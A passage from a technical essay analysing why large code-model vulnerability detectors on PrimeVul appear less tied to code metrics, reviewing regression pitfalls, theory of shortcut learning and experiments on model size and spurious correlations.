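These other reasons could include real analysis or simple features outside the 23. Memorization is also possible, since most of PrimeVul's functions are training data, and a model that has memorized one version of a function may change its output abruptly when given the next. The large model may also be erratic and respond to trivial details of the text.

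In this example, the metrics account for a smaller share of the changes in the large model's output, but the large model is just as sensitive to them as the small one. The share is useful for finding what mostly determines the detector's output. To learn whether padding a function with variables can trigger a false alarm, we need the sensitivity, and by that measure the two models are equally easy to fool.

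According to Shalizi, R² values are comparable only between regressions on the same data with the same response variable. The commit test uses the same kind of edits for every detector, but the response variable changes because it is the output of the detector being tested.

The two models would be equally sensitive to the metrics only if the large model's output changes had more than eight times the variance of the small model's. If the variances were equal, an R² of 0.05 would mean that the metrics typically move the large model's output by about 0.02, roughly a third as much as the small model's. The published R² values aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

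The invented numbers would be hard to believe for CodeGen 2.5. If a total variance of 0.08 came from outputs jumping between nearly 0 and nearly 1, about 8% of edits would have to cause a jump. CodeGen 2.5 flags only about 5.5% of functions, so roughly three-quarters of the flagged functions would have to lose their flag after one ordinary commit. But if every variance in the table were ten times smaller, R² would stay the same and only about 7% of the flagged functions would have to lose their flag. Without the real variances, I think equal sensitivity is possible, and it is quite likely that sensitivity drops somewhat less than you would conclude from the R² values.

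Publishing the variance of each detector's output changes, and the variance of the part that the regression predicts, would settle most of this. Publishing the individual output changes would also help distinguish between the original two explanations. Few of the edits are repairs, so a detector that analysed code correctly should keep nearly the same output after most of them, while one that used unmeasured surface features would react to many.

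### Confident outputs and curved relationships

The regression also works on probabilities, which can hide a response. A classification head first computes a score $z$, which can be any number, and then converts it into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-z})$. This function is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so raising $z$ by 1 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if $z$ starts at 0, but only from 0.0003 to 0.0009 if $z$ starts at −8.

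Suppose each extra local variable raises $z$ by 0.5 in both detector A and detector B. Detector A starts at a probability of 0.5 for all four functions in the table. Detector B starts at 0.5 for the second function and 0.0003 for the other three.

| Change in local variables | Change in $z$ (both) | Change in output, A | Change in output, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1.5 | +0.32 | +0.0012 |
| +1 | +0.5 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
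| −1 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.0001 |
| −3 | −1.5 | −0.32 | −0.0003 |

A linear regression on the output changes gives an R² of nearly 1 for detector A and 0.07 for detector B. Yet in both detectors, the number of added variables completely determines the change in $z$. Detector B's output changes visibly only for the function it was unsure about, and the size of that change has little to do with how many variables the programmer added.

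This could affect the large models more if fine-tuning made them more confident, as it often does when a model can fit all its training examples. But the team kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, and that loss penalizes confident mistakes. The small models must also give low probabilities to most functions, because so few are vulnerable. Repeating the regression with changes in $z$ would remove the problem.

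The linear fit can also miss a dependence on relative size. Bian and colleagues use the logarithm of length, so that differences measure relative changes. Adding 10 tokens to a 20-token function raises the logarithm by 0.41, but adding 10 to a 2,000-token function raises it by only 0.005. If a detector responded to relative size, a regression on raw counts would predict the same effect for both edits and be wrong about both. Weissberg and colleagues used logarithms when they recovered the metrics from the embeddings, but they describe the inputs to the commit test as plain differences in the metrics.

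A detector may also use the same count differently in different code. More pointer arithmetic might raise its output for a function that parses files and lower it for one that does numerical work. These effects could cancel over a mixed collection of commits. Shalizi notes that a regression can give a slope near zero when the real relationship is nonlinear. This limitation applies to the results for all five detectors, so it explains the contrast only if the large models depend on the count in a more complicated way than the small ones do. That is plausible because models with more capacity can fit more complicated functions, but the commit test provides no evidence for it.

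### Correlation across functions but not within them

The large models passed the correlation test but failed the commit test. These results are compatible because the correlation test compares unrelated functions, while the commit test compares versions of the same function.

Unrelated functions differ in length far more than two versions of the same function usually do. The middle three of Bian and colleagues' five length groups run from 80 to 660 tokens, a factor of about eight, whereas an ordinary commit may change a function's length by only about 10%. In Shalizi's formula, a smaller range of $X$ lowers R² even if the slope stays the same.

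By a rough estimate, this effect can be strong. Judging by the boundaries of the length groups, the logarithm of length has a standard deviation of about 1.26 across functions. If edits typically change the logarithm by 0.1, its variance is about 160 times smaller in the commit test. If the noise were equally large in both tests, a dependence on length that gives an R² of 0.30 across functions would then give about 0.003 across edits.

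In practice, the noise should be much smaller across edits, because two versions of a function share a purpose and most of their text. For UniXcoder, it must be small enough to leave the metrics' effect visible, since they explain 42% of its output changes. The smaller range shows how a model can pass one test and fail the other, but it doesn't explain why only the large models did.

A common cause could also produce the pattern. For example, a detector might recognise functions that read image files and give them a high output. Such functions tend to have many local variables, so the detector's output correlates with the variable count across PrimeVul. When a programmer adds two variables for a progress bar, the function still reads image files, so the output stays the same.

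*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* points out that fix pairs control for an author's style and the habits of a codebase, which both vary between unrelated functions. If one project has long functions and many known vulnerabilities, and a detector recognises the project from its naming conventions, its outputs would correlate with function length even if it did not use length.

This pattern fits the team's preferred explanation, because recognising a project or a type of code would be a shortcut. It also fits deeper analysis of the code, because the true labels correlate with the metrics across functions and ordinary edits rarely change whether a function is vulnerable.

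### Size, architecture and pretraining

Even if the large models are less sensitive to the metrics, their size may not be the reason. The three small models are all encoders, and the two large ones are decoders, which process each token using only that token and the ones before it.

Whether a model is an encoder or a decoder can matter more than its size. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same data and nearly the same recipe. The models in each pair differed in the direction of attention and in the training task, which was filling in hidden tokens for encoders and predicting the next token for decoders. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%. Training the decoders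 on the encoders' task for another 50 billion tokens didn't close the gap.

Architecture can also affect which associations a model learns. When Weller and colleagues had encoders and decoders trained on identical data choose pronouns in sentences about people with various jobs, the encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often. The test did not involve vulnerabilities, but encoders and decoders might also differ in how readily they learn the link between code size and vulnerability.

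The pretraining data differed too. Guo and colleagues pretrained UniXcoder on functions in Ruby, Java, Python, PHP, Go and JavaScript, so it probably saw very little C or C++ before fine-tuning. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* reports that StarCoder 2's training collection contains around 900 billion tokens and builds on an archive of code in over 600 languages. A model may have to rely on general properties such as size if it has seen too little C to learn more specific features. In that case, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained on enough C might also show an R² near zero.

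UniXcoder's pretraining input included syntax trees, which the team uses to compute all 23 metrics. PDBERT learned to predict dependencies between parts of a program, while LineVul's pretraining used only code and natural-language text. The three models rank in the same order by R² as by how much program structure their pretraining involved. With only three models, the match may well be chance, but the difference in pretraining would explain the order about as well as the team's suggestion that better detectors depend more on the metrics.

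The small and large models may also have been fine-tuned differently. *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware* (2026) describes full fine-tuning for UniXcoder but LoRA, which needs less memory, for decoders with 7 billion or more parameters. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Weissberg and colleagues trained each model on a single GPU. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model with a standard optimizer takes over 100 gigabytes of memory, more than one such GPU has, so they probably used a memory-saving method for the large models. If that method changed the large models less, they may have learned less of PrimeVul's correlation between code size and vulnerability.

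Models of the same size can differ a lot in accuracy. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared four code models, keeping their pretrained weights fixed and training only the added components. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, was almost 6 percentage points more accurate than the other 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-Coder-7B. A model with 1.3 billion parameters also beat Qwen-Coder-7B, by 2.5 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

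The most reliable way to separate the two explanations is to pretrain the models again under controlled conditions. Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining* for earlier code models, whose original training sets ranged from 8.35 million to 230 million functions. They gave encoders and decoders the same number of layers and the same input limits, and trained every model with the same setup.

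The models from *Seq vs Seq* would be a good start for testing the effect of size, since they come in six sizes and about 15% of the text in their main training phase was code. Running the commit test on them would show whether R² falls with size within each architecture, and whether it differs between an encoder and a decoder of the same size. The largest has only 1 billion parameters, though, so the test would miss a drop that begins between 1 and 7 billion.

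## Theory: when extra capacity favours a shortcut and when it does not

Mathematical results on simple models disagree about how extra capacity affects reliance on a shortcut. The best-known result, a theorem by Sagawa and colleagues, gives conditions under which a large model relies on the shortcut and a small one does not. Other results suggest that size makes little difference, or that larger models add rarer and more specific features. None of these results covers a pretrained language model fine-tuned as a classifier, so whether they apply to one depends on their assumptions.

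### How a linear classifier memorizes

In the theorem, each example has a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, both either +1 or −1. For vulnerability detection, $y$ could stand for "vulnerable" and $a$ for "long". The two agree in most examples, the majority, and disagree in the minority. The classifier receives a core feature, a spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

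The core feature is the label plus random noise, and the spurious feature is the attribute plus random noise. The noise features are random numbers unrelated to the label or the attribute. The classifier multiplies every feature by a weight, adds the results and uses the sign of the sum as its prediction. A larger $N$ gives it more weights, so $N$ represents capacity.

Noise features don't help with new examples, but they make memorization possible. When $N$ is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple $\alpha_i$ of example $i$'s noise vector to the classifier's weights therefore shifts its output on that example by about $\alpha_i \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and leaves its output on all other examples nearly unchanged. Sagawa and colleagues call an example memorized if $|\alpha_i|$ exceeds a threshold.

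With so many weights, countless solutions classify the whole training set correctly, and the training method determines which one results. Logistic regression without a penalty on the weights converges to the max-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. Up to scale, this is the solution with the smallest weights that still gives each example a margin of 1:

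$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Memorization makes the weights larger. Suppose the core and spurious features alone give example $i$ a margin of $m_i$. If $m_i$ is below 1, memorization has to supply the difference. Because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, the costs simply add up:

$$\|w\|^2 \approx w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - m_i)^2.$$

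The first two terms do not grow with the number of examples, but the sum does. On a large training set, the total is therefore smallest for the classifier whose general rule leaves the least to memorize. A classifier that uses only the shortcut has to memorize the minority, while one that uses only the core feature has to memorize the examples in every group where noise hides the label.

### Counting the exceptions

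In a training set of 3,000 examples where the spurious feature has no noise and the core feature's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the core feature has the wrong sign in 15.9% of examples, or about 476.

| Share of exceptions to the shortcut | Left to memorize with the shortcut | Left to memorize with the core feature | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 476 | Shortcut |
| 20% | 600 | 476 | Core feature |

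A classifier that memorizes as little as possible uses the shortcut when 10% of examples are exceptions to it, even though the core feature would work far better on that minority. It uses the core feature instead when the share of exceptions is 20%.

This count simplifies the margin condition by treating each example as either right or wrong. The condition requires a margin of 1, so an example barely on the correct side also needs some memorization, and a badly wrong example needs more than a slightly wrong one. Using the squared penalties in the formula above and ignoring the first two terms, the best shortcut-only solution has a penalty of 0.36 per example with 10% exceptions and 0.64 with 20%. The best core-only solution has a penalty of 0.46 in both cases. The shortcut is still favoured at 10% and the core feature at 20%, but the two penalties are equal at about 13% exceptions instead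 of 16%. A real solution can also put weight on both features, so the change is gradual.

The simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, also with 3,000 examples, fit this explanation. Extra capacity raised the worst-group error only if the majority group was large enough and the shortcut was not too noisy compared with the core feature. When the majority and minority groups were the same size, extra capacity lowered the worst-group error.

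### The theorem and its dependence on reweighting

The theorem requires that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and that there are at least 100 exceptions, so the number of majority examples, $n_{\text{maj}}$, is at least 200,000. The core feature must be noisy ($\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$) and the spurious feature almost noiseless ($\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le 1/(16 \log 100 n_{\text{maj}})$). The noise vectors also can't be too long ($\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$), which ensures that memorizing examples requires large weights. If $N$ is large enough, then with high probability the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than the 1/2 expected from random guessing.

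The proof first constructs a solution that uses the shortcut and memorizes only the minority examples. The minimum-norm solution can't have a larger norm than this one, so it can memorize at most one in 200 majority examples. A classifier that relied on the noisy core feature would have to memorize many more. The minimum-norm solution must therefore rely on the shortcut, so it misclassifies most new minority examples.

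The small model in the theorem has no noise features ($N = 0$), so it can't memorize anything. Its worst-group error is below 1/4 when one example in 2,001 is an exception to the shortcut, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$, the shortcut is noiseless and data is unlimited. This bound holds only if training reweights the examples so that the minority counts as much as the majority. Any weight on the shortcut then hurts the minority as much as it helps the majority, so the best weight is zero.

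Without reweighting, the small model would use the shortcut as well. By my calculation from the same distributions, ordinary logistic regression with unlimited data would misclassify more than 99% of the minority. Reweighting makes no difference to the large model, because it can satisfy every margin condition whatever weights the examples have. The theorem shows that extra capacity can cancel the benefit of reweighting, but it doesn't show that capacity makes ordinary training worse. In the image experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training gave a high worst-group error at every model size. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes overparameterized models as more susceptible to shortcuts in general, which goes further than this result.

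Ordinary fine-tuning on PrimeVul does not balance long and short functions within each class. If the theorem's logic applied, small and large detectors would both rely on the shortcut, and there would be no reason to expect the large ones to rely on it less. This counts against the explanation that Weissberg and colleagues' result comes from larger detectors analysing code more deeply.

It also suggests a way for memorization to lower R² in the commit test. The large classifier puts a high weight on the shortcut, so its output is sensitive to the shortcut. But its output on a memorized exception also depends on that example's noise features, and an edit that replaced them would remove the correction. With the weights used in the proof, the score of such an example could fall from at least 1 to about −1.3 after a single edit. The size of these jumps would depend little on how much the metrics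 changed. If the jumps explain the large detectors' results, the biggest output changes should occur in exceptions such as short vulnerable functions.

### Why a regression model uses a spurious feature

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study ordinary training without reweighting. They split each input into a core part and a spurious part, and the label depends only on the core part. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they keep it, replace the core part with one from an unrelated example, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For a picture of a boat on a blue background, this means replacing the boat with a truck and checking whether the output still leans towards "boat".

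The analysis begins with linear regression. With no penalty on large weights and more examples than inputs, the expected covariance is zero. The spurious part adds no information once the model has the core part, so the regression gives it no weight apart from random error.

A penalty on squared weights (ridge regression) changes this, because sharing weight between two correlated features is cheaper than putting it all on one. Suppose there is one core and one spurious feature, both with variance 1, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, and the label equals the core feature plus noise. Bombari and Mondelli's formula for the covariance then reduces to

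$$C = \frac{\rho^2 \tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \rho^2},$$

where $\tau$ is an effective penalty that increases with the one chosen for training. For $\rho = 0.8$:

| Effective penalty $\tau$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Covariance $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Reliance on the spurious feature rises with the penalty at first, then falls as the penalty shrinks both weights towards zero.

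The spurious weight can reduce error as long as the correlation holds. At $\tau = 0.6$, the model's squared error, excluding label noise, is 0.11. If we set the spurious weight to zero and keep the core weight at 0.50, the error rises to 0.25, because the spurious feature was compensating for part of the reduction in the core weight. On data where the two features are independent, the spurious weight increases the error from 0.25 to 0.31.

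Some penalty usually improves predictions on new data from the same source because it limits the effect of noisy training labels. Bombari and Mondelli prove that when examples greatly outnumber inputs and the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance on the spurious part is positive and increases with the penalty. Choosing a model by its loss on data from the same source therefore favours some reliance on a shortcut. Weissberg and colleagues chose each detector's final version by its validation loss on functions from the same dataset as the training functions.

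The simplicity of the spurious part also matters. Here, a feature is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as with a background whose pixels all change together. One of the paper's upper bounds on the covariance increases with the variance along the strongest direction. In photographs of boats and trucks, making the backgrounds less simple in this sense reduced the models' reliance on them.

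For overparameterized models, Bombari and Mondelli use a network with a random, fixed first layer and $p$ trainable weights. When $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, its predictions match those of a linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n} \cdot \frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\, p}\,\lambda.$$

Here $2d$ is the number of inputs, $\lambda$ is the penalty used in training, and $\tilde{\mu}^2/\mu_1^2$ measures how nonlinear the network's units are. The first term remains even if $\lambda$ is zero, so the network still behaves as if it were penalized and learns the spurious feature where an unpenalized linear regression would not.

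The first term doesn't contain $p$, so once a network is heavily overparameterized, adding weights hardly changes its reliance on the spurious part. The small detectors in Weissberg and colleagues' study already have about 700 parameters for every training function in PrimeVul, so this theory gives no reason to expect that reliance to drop between 125 million and 7 billion parameters. Like the memorization theorem, it is more consistent with larger models using unmeasured simple features, or with a measurement problem, than with deeper analysis of the code.

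The two theories differ on what a small model does under ordinary training because they make different assumptions about the label. In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, the core part contains all the information the input has about the label. In Sagawa and colleagues' setting, the core feature is a noisy measurement of the label, so the shortcut supplies information that the core feature lacks. Vulnerability detection is probably closer to the second case, because whether a function is vulnerable often depends on code elsewhere in the program, and a repair may lie beyond the model's input limit. Even a detector that analysed the visible code perfectly could then improve its average score by also using length.

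### Simplicity bias

Neural networks may also prefer a shortcut because it is simpler, even if it is noisier than the core feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this on artificial data whose features need boundaries of differing complexity. One threshold on the simplest feature separates the classes. Along a "7-slab" feature, the classes alternate in seven bands, so a classifier needs six thresholds.

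In one experiment, a classifier could reach 95% accuracy using the simple feature alone and 100% using any one of the 7-slab features. The trained networks reached about 95% on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled, so they depended on it completely. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks of the same kind learned the 7-slab features and reached 100%, which shows that the first networks did not fail to learn those features for lack of capacity.

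The networks used the simple feature even though it left about 5% of the examples unexplained and the complex features left none. They also fitted most of these exceptions, with training accuracies of 98.4% to 99.9%. Counting exceptions would have predicted that the networks would use the complex features. Sagawa and colleagues had themselves suggested that a training procedure might skip an accurate core feature because it is too complex.

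Size made almost no difference in this experiment. Widening a one-layer network from 100 to 300 units raised its test accuracy from 94.0% to 94.8%, and adding a second layer had no clear effect. Shah and colleagues also proved that a one-layer network, even an overparameterized one, relies almost entirely on the simple feature in a related dataset. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias, so depth may make the problem worse.

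These are small networks trained from scratch on data designed for the purpose. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The problem is worse for code, where a count of local variables looks simple to a person but requires a transformer to combine information from the whole function. A single telling function name may be much easier for the model to use. Simplicity bias therefore fits well with the idea that the large detectors use simple features outside the 23 metrics.

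### When a complex feature becomes worth learning

If networks always took the simplest feature, more data would never help them drop a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that the choice depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression. To transmit the labels of $n$ examples, a sender first describes a predictive model, which takes $L$ bits, and then corrects its predictions, which takes some number of extra bits per example. The preferred model has the lowest total:

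$$L + n \times (\text{extra bits per example}).$$

Here is an invented example with three candidates:

| Feature used | Bits to describe the model | Extra bits per example | Cheapest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 1,000 | 0.30 | Up to 20,000 examples |
| Core feature | 5,000 | 0.10 | 20,000 to 400,000 examples |
| Core feature plus clues to the data's source | 25,000 | 0.05 | More than 400,000 examples |

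The core feature takes 4,000 more bits to encode than the shortcut but saves 0.20 bits per example, so using it gives a shorter total description after 20,000 examples. With more data, encoding clues to the source, such as a project's naming habits, can also shorten the total. These clues improve predictions on similar data but may fail on new projects, so more data can first increase a model's robustness and then reduce it.

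Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. They estimated the description lengths from how many examples a network needed to learn each feature, then predicted the dataset sizes at which networks would switch features. The predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually.

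Only 2.7% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable, so each label contains about 0.18 bits of information, and the roughly 180,000 training labels contain about 32,000 bits in total. Under the theory, a model that takes more than 32,000 bits to describe always adds more bits than it saves in encoding the labels, however accurate it is. A model that learned to analyse C code from these labels alone would almost certainly need a longer description than that.

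Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already has much of the structure it needs in its weights, so complex features become worth learning with fewer labelled examples. A 7-billion-parameter model that has seen a lot of C could then learn a core feature from PrimeVul when a small model could not. Of these theories, this one best supports the idea that larger models analyse code more deeply. But pretraining would also make it easier to recognise projects and coding styles, and a model could base its predictions on these instead of code size without getting better at detection on new projects.

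### The long tail of rarer features

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an account of what larger language models add. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta, each either learned or not learned. One quantum might be a fact, another the skill of continuing a numbered list. Training produces the most frequently useful quanta first, and the usefulness of the $k$-th quantum follows a power law:

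$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with 7 billion parameters learns about 56 times as many quanta as one with 125 million. The extra quanta are rarely needed, so average predictions improve much less than in proportion to the number of quanta. The part of the loss that learning can remove falls in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of quanta learned. With $\alpha = 0.083$, which Michaud and colleagues measured on a family of language models, learning 56 times as many quanta reduces this part by only about 28%.

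The idea works well on an artificial task made of 500 separate puzzles. Larger networks learned more of the puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. The evidence from language models is weaker. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, so each would have to depend on several quanta. A search for quanta in the smallest model found groups whose sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24. The predicted exponent was −1.08, and the difference is smaller than the method's uncertainty of at least 0.2. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn comes in discrete pieces. They also acknowledge that scaling might completely change what a network learns instead of adding to it.

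If the model is right, larger detectors keep the common features and add rarer ones. They could still respond to code size as much as small detectors do, while thousands of narrower features also affect their output. R² would fall because the metrics would explain a smaller share of the changes in output. This fits both Weissberg and colleagues' suggestion that larger models have more specific features and the possibility that sensitivity to the metrics never fell. But the model ranks features only by how often they help, so a rare feature could be a core one, such as a missing check before a particular library call, or a shortcut, such as an identifier common in one vulnerable project.

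### Where the assumptions fail for pretrained code models

The memorization theorem applies only when a shortcut has very few exceptions. Length in PrimeVul has many, since more than 90% of the functions in the longest group are safe. Suppose a fixed rule performed like the metric-based detector, catching 28% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagging 3.5% of safe ones. Across PrimeVul, it would leave about 12,000 exceptions to memorize, made up of 4,400 missed vulnerabilities and 7,600 false alarms. A rule that called every function safe would leave 6,062, the number of vulnerable functions.

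A rule makes fewer errors than "always safe" only if more than half of its alarms are correct, and none of the detectors in the study comes close. Detectors may still use length, because a feature can make memorization easier by adjusting the scores slightly. But the theorem's shortcut has an advantage mainly because it explains nearly the whole training set, and length does not do that in PrimeVul.

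Memorization would also work differently in code. The theorem assumes that memorizing one example leaves the predictions for all others unchanged, but real functions share library calls, idioms and sometimes most of their text, and the two versions in a fix pair may be almost identical. A correction learned for one function will therefore change the predictions for similar ones. If those functions come from the same project, the result may be hard to distinguish from a project-specific shortcut.

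The theorem also describes training that continues until the classifier fits every example. Weissberg and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, which probably came before the model had memorized every exception. Bombari and Mondelli note that early stopping is related to a ridge penalty, so their results may describe these detectors better than the theorem does. However, their network has a fixed first layer, while fine-tuning usually changes all layers.

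The biggest difference between these settings and code models is pretraining. In the theorem, the core feature is equally noisy at every model size, and Shah and colleagues' networks start from random weights. A larger pretrained model may start with a more accurate version of the core feature. In the counting example with 10% exceptions, reducing the core feature's noise from 1 to 0.7 would cut the number of examples left to memorize from 476 to about 230, fewer than the 300 left when using the shortcut. The same theory would then predict reliance on the core feature instead of the shortcut, provided that pretraining on more code makes flaws easier to recognise.

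## Experiments that vary model size on data with a known shortcut

Outside code, researchers can often choose the shortcut and train models of several sizes on the same data. The first two large comparisons, from 2020 and 2021, appeared to contradict each other. In one, bigger networks did far worse than smaller ones on the group of examples where the shortcut fails, and in the other they did as well or better.

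### Two opposite results on the same pictures

Sagawa and colleagues tested classifiers on images as well as on simulated data. The images came from Waterbirds and from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender, because few of the blond people are men. The team reweighted the groups, as in its theorem.

On CelebA, they trained a small image network and increased its width, the number of units in each layer, from 1 to 96 times a base size. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of new images in its worst group. It also misclassified 12.4% of that group's training images, so it was too small to memorize all of its training data. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group error on new images rose to over 60%, while the average error fell throughout.

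On Waterbirds, the team kept a pretrained network fixed and trained classifiers on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations. It never fell below 42.4% for classifiers large enough to fit every training image. In the simulations, the harm from extra capacity disappeared when the team replaced the shortcut with noise, which supports the view that reliance on the shortcut caused the harm.

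In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network and of BERT, a text encoder. They used ordinary training, without reweighting, and trained each model until it fitted nearly all its training data. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error than one with 18 layers.

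Larger pretrained BERT models also did better on the worst group in MultiNLI. The shortcut there is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which usually means the two sentences contradict each other. Size made no clear difference on CelebA, or on any of the datasets when the networks started from random weights.

The training objective explains much of the disagreement. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, regardless of model size. Reweighting lowered the error only for small models, as in the max-margin theorem. Increasing model size therefore removed the benefit of reweighting, which Pham and colleagues' models never had.

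Pretraining explains most of the remaining difference between the two results. In the Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, all the classifiers received the outputs of the same pretrained network, so a larger classifier could memorize more training examples but had no better information about the bird. Pham and colleagues enlarged the pretrained network itself, which probably made it better at recognizing birds.

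Lower worst-group error doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies less on the shortcut. Suppose a classifier adds a score for the bird to a score for the background and predicts "waterbird" when the total is positive. For a waterbird on land, a small network might give the bird +1 and the background −1.5, for a total of −0.5 and a wrong answer. A larger network that gives the bird +2 and the background −1.5 gets a total of +0.5 and answers correctly, but changing the background would still move both networks' totals equally far. Weissberg and colleagues' commit test has the same ambiguity.

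### Removing data instead of reweighting it

Sagawa and colleagues also tried subsampling, which means discarding examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. Pham and colleagues count 1,387 blond men among CelebA's 162,770 training images, so four groups of that size leave only 3.4% of the data. The results on CelebA were:

| Training method | Network | Average error | Worst-group error |
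|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | Narrowest | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Reweighted | Wide | Below 11.3% | Over 60% |
| Ordinary | Widest | 4.6% | Over 50% |
| Subsampled | Wide | 11.1% | 15.1% |

With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data. Subsampling and reweighting both nominally balance the groups, but only subsampling removes the majority examples that a model using the core feature would have to memorize.

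Balancing vulnerable and safe functions by length would discard most of the training data in PrimeVul, a vulnerability detection dataset. If its five length groups are equally large, the shortest contains about 100 vulnerable functions. Keeping 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions in each group would leave about 1,000 of roughly 180,000 functions, and would control for only one of the possible shortcuts.

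A stronger penalty on large weights also lowered the worst-group error of wide reweighted networks, but it raised their average error. On CelebA, a narrow network still did best, so the penalty did not fully remove the harm from size. On Waterbirds, larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones with the penalty. The harm from size is therefore greatest when a model fits every training example, which the detectors in Weissberg and colleagues' study may not have done.

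### Hard tasks and impossible tasks

Size can also have opposite effects under the same training method, depending on how well the core feature predicts the label. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) trained small networks of different widths and depths on artificial points with two yes-or-no labels, A and B. They broke the correlation between the labels in some of the training data but kept it in most, so a network could still predict A from features that belonged to B. They measured how much the networks did this by comparing accuracy on new points with and without the correlation.

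They made three versions of the task:

- In the easy version, a straight line separated the two values of A. Accuracy fell by less than 1% when the correlation disappeared, even if only 1% of the training points had broken it.
- In the difficult version, a complicated curve separated the values perfectly, while B needed a simpler one. Larger networks relied less on B.
- In the impossible version, the two values of A overlapped, so A's own features could not settle every case. Larger networks relied more on B, especially when few training points broke the correlation.

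The difficult version probably favoured large networks because small ones could not represent the curve. In the impossible version, extra capacity could not improve the core feature, but it could help a network memorize points. This setup is close to the conditions of the max-margin theorem.

Vulnerability detection resembles both versions, because some flaws, such as the missing bounds check in `copy_rows`, are visible in the function itself, while others depend on code elsewhere in the program. If these results carried over, a larger detector might rely less on length when the flaw is visible in the function and more when it depends on other code.

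Sreekumar and Boddeti also measured the statistical relationship between the vectors a network used for A and those it used for B. When the task was simple enough, the two sets of vectors could be strongly related without any loss of accuracy on points that broke the correlation. This illustrates why recovering a code metric from a detector's embedding doesn't show that the detector's predictions depend on that metric.

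### Text classifiers with up to 13 billion parameters

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared BERT, an encoder with about 110 million parameters, with Llama 2 decoders of 7 and 13 billion parameters. These models resemble the detectors in Weissberg and colleagues' study. The team fine-tuned each model on reviews or comments to which they had added a shortcut.

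In the simplest case, they inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. It appeared in none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star, half of the three-star, three quarters of the four-star, and all of the five-star reviews. A second test set reversed these proportions. If the five ratings are equally common, a classifier that answers "five stars" when the word is present and "one star" when it is absent scores 40% on the normal test and 0% on the reversed one.

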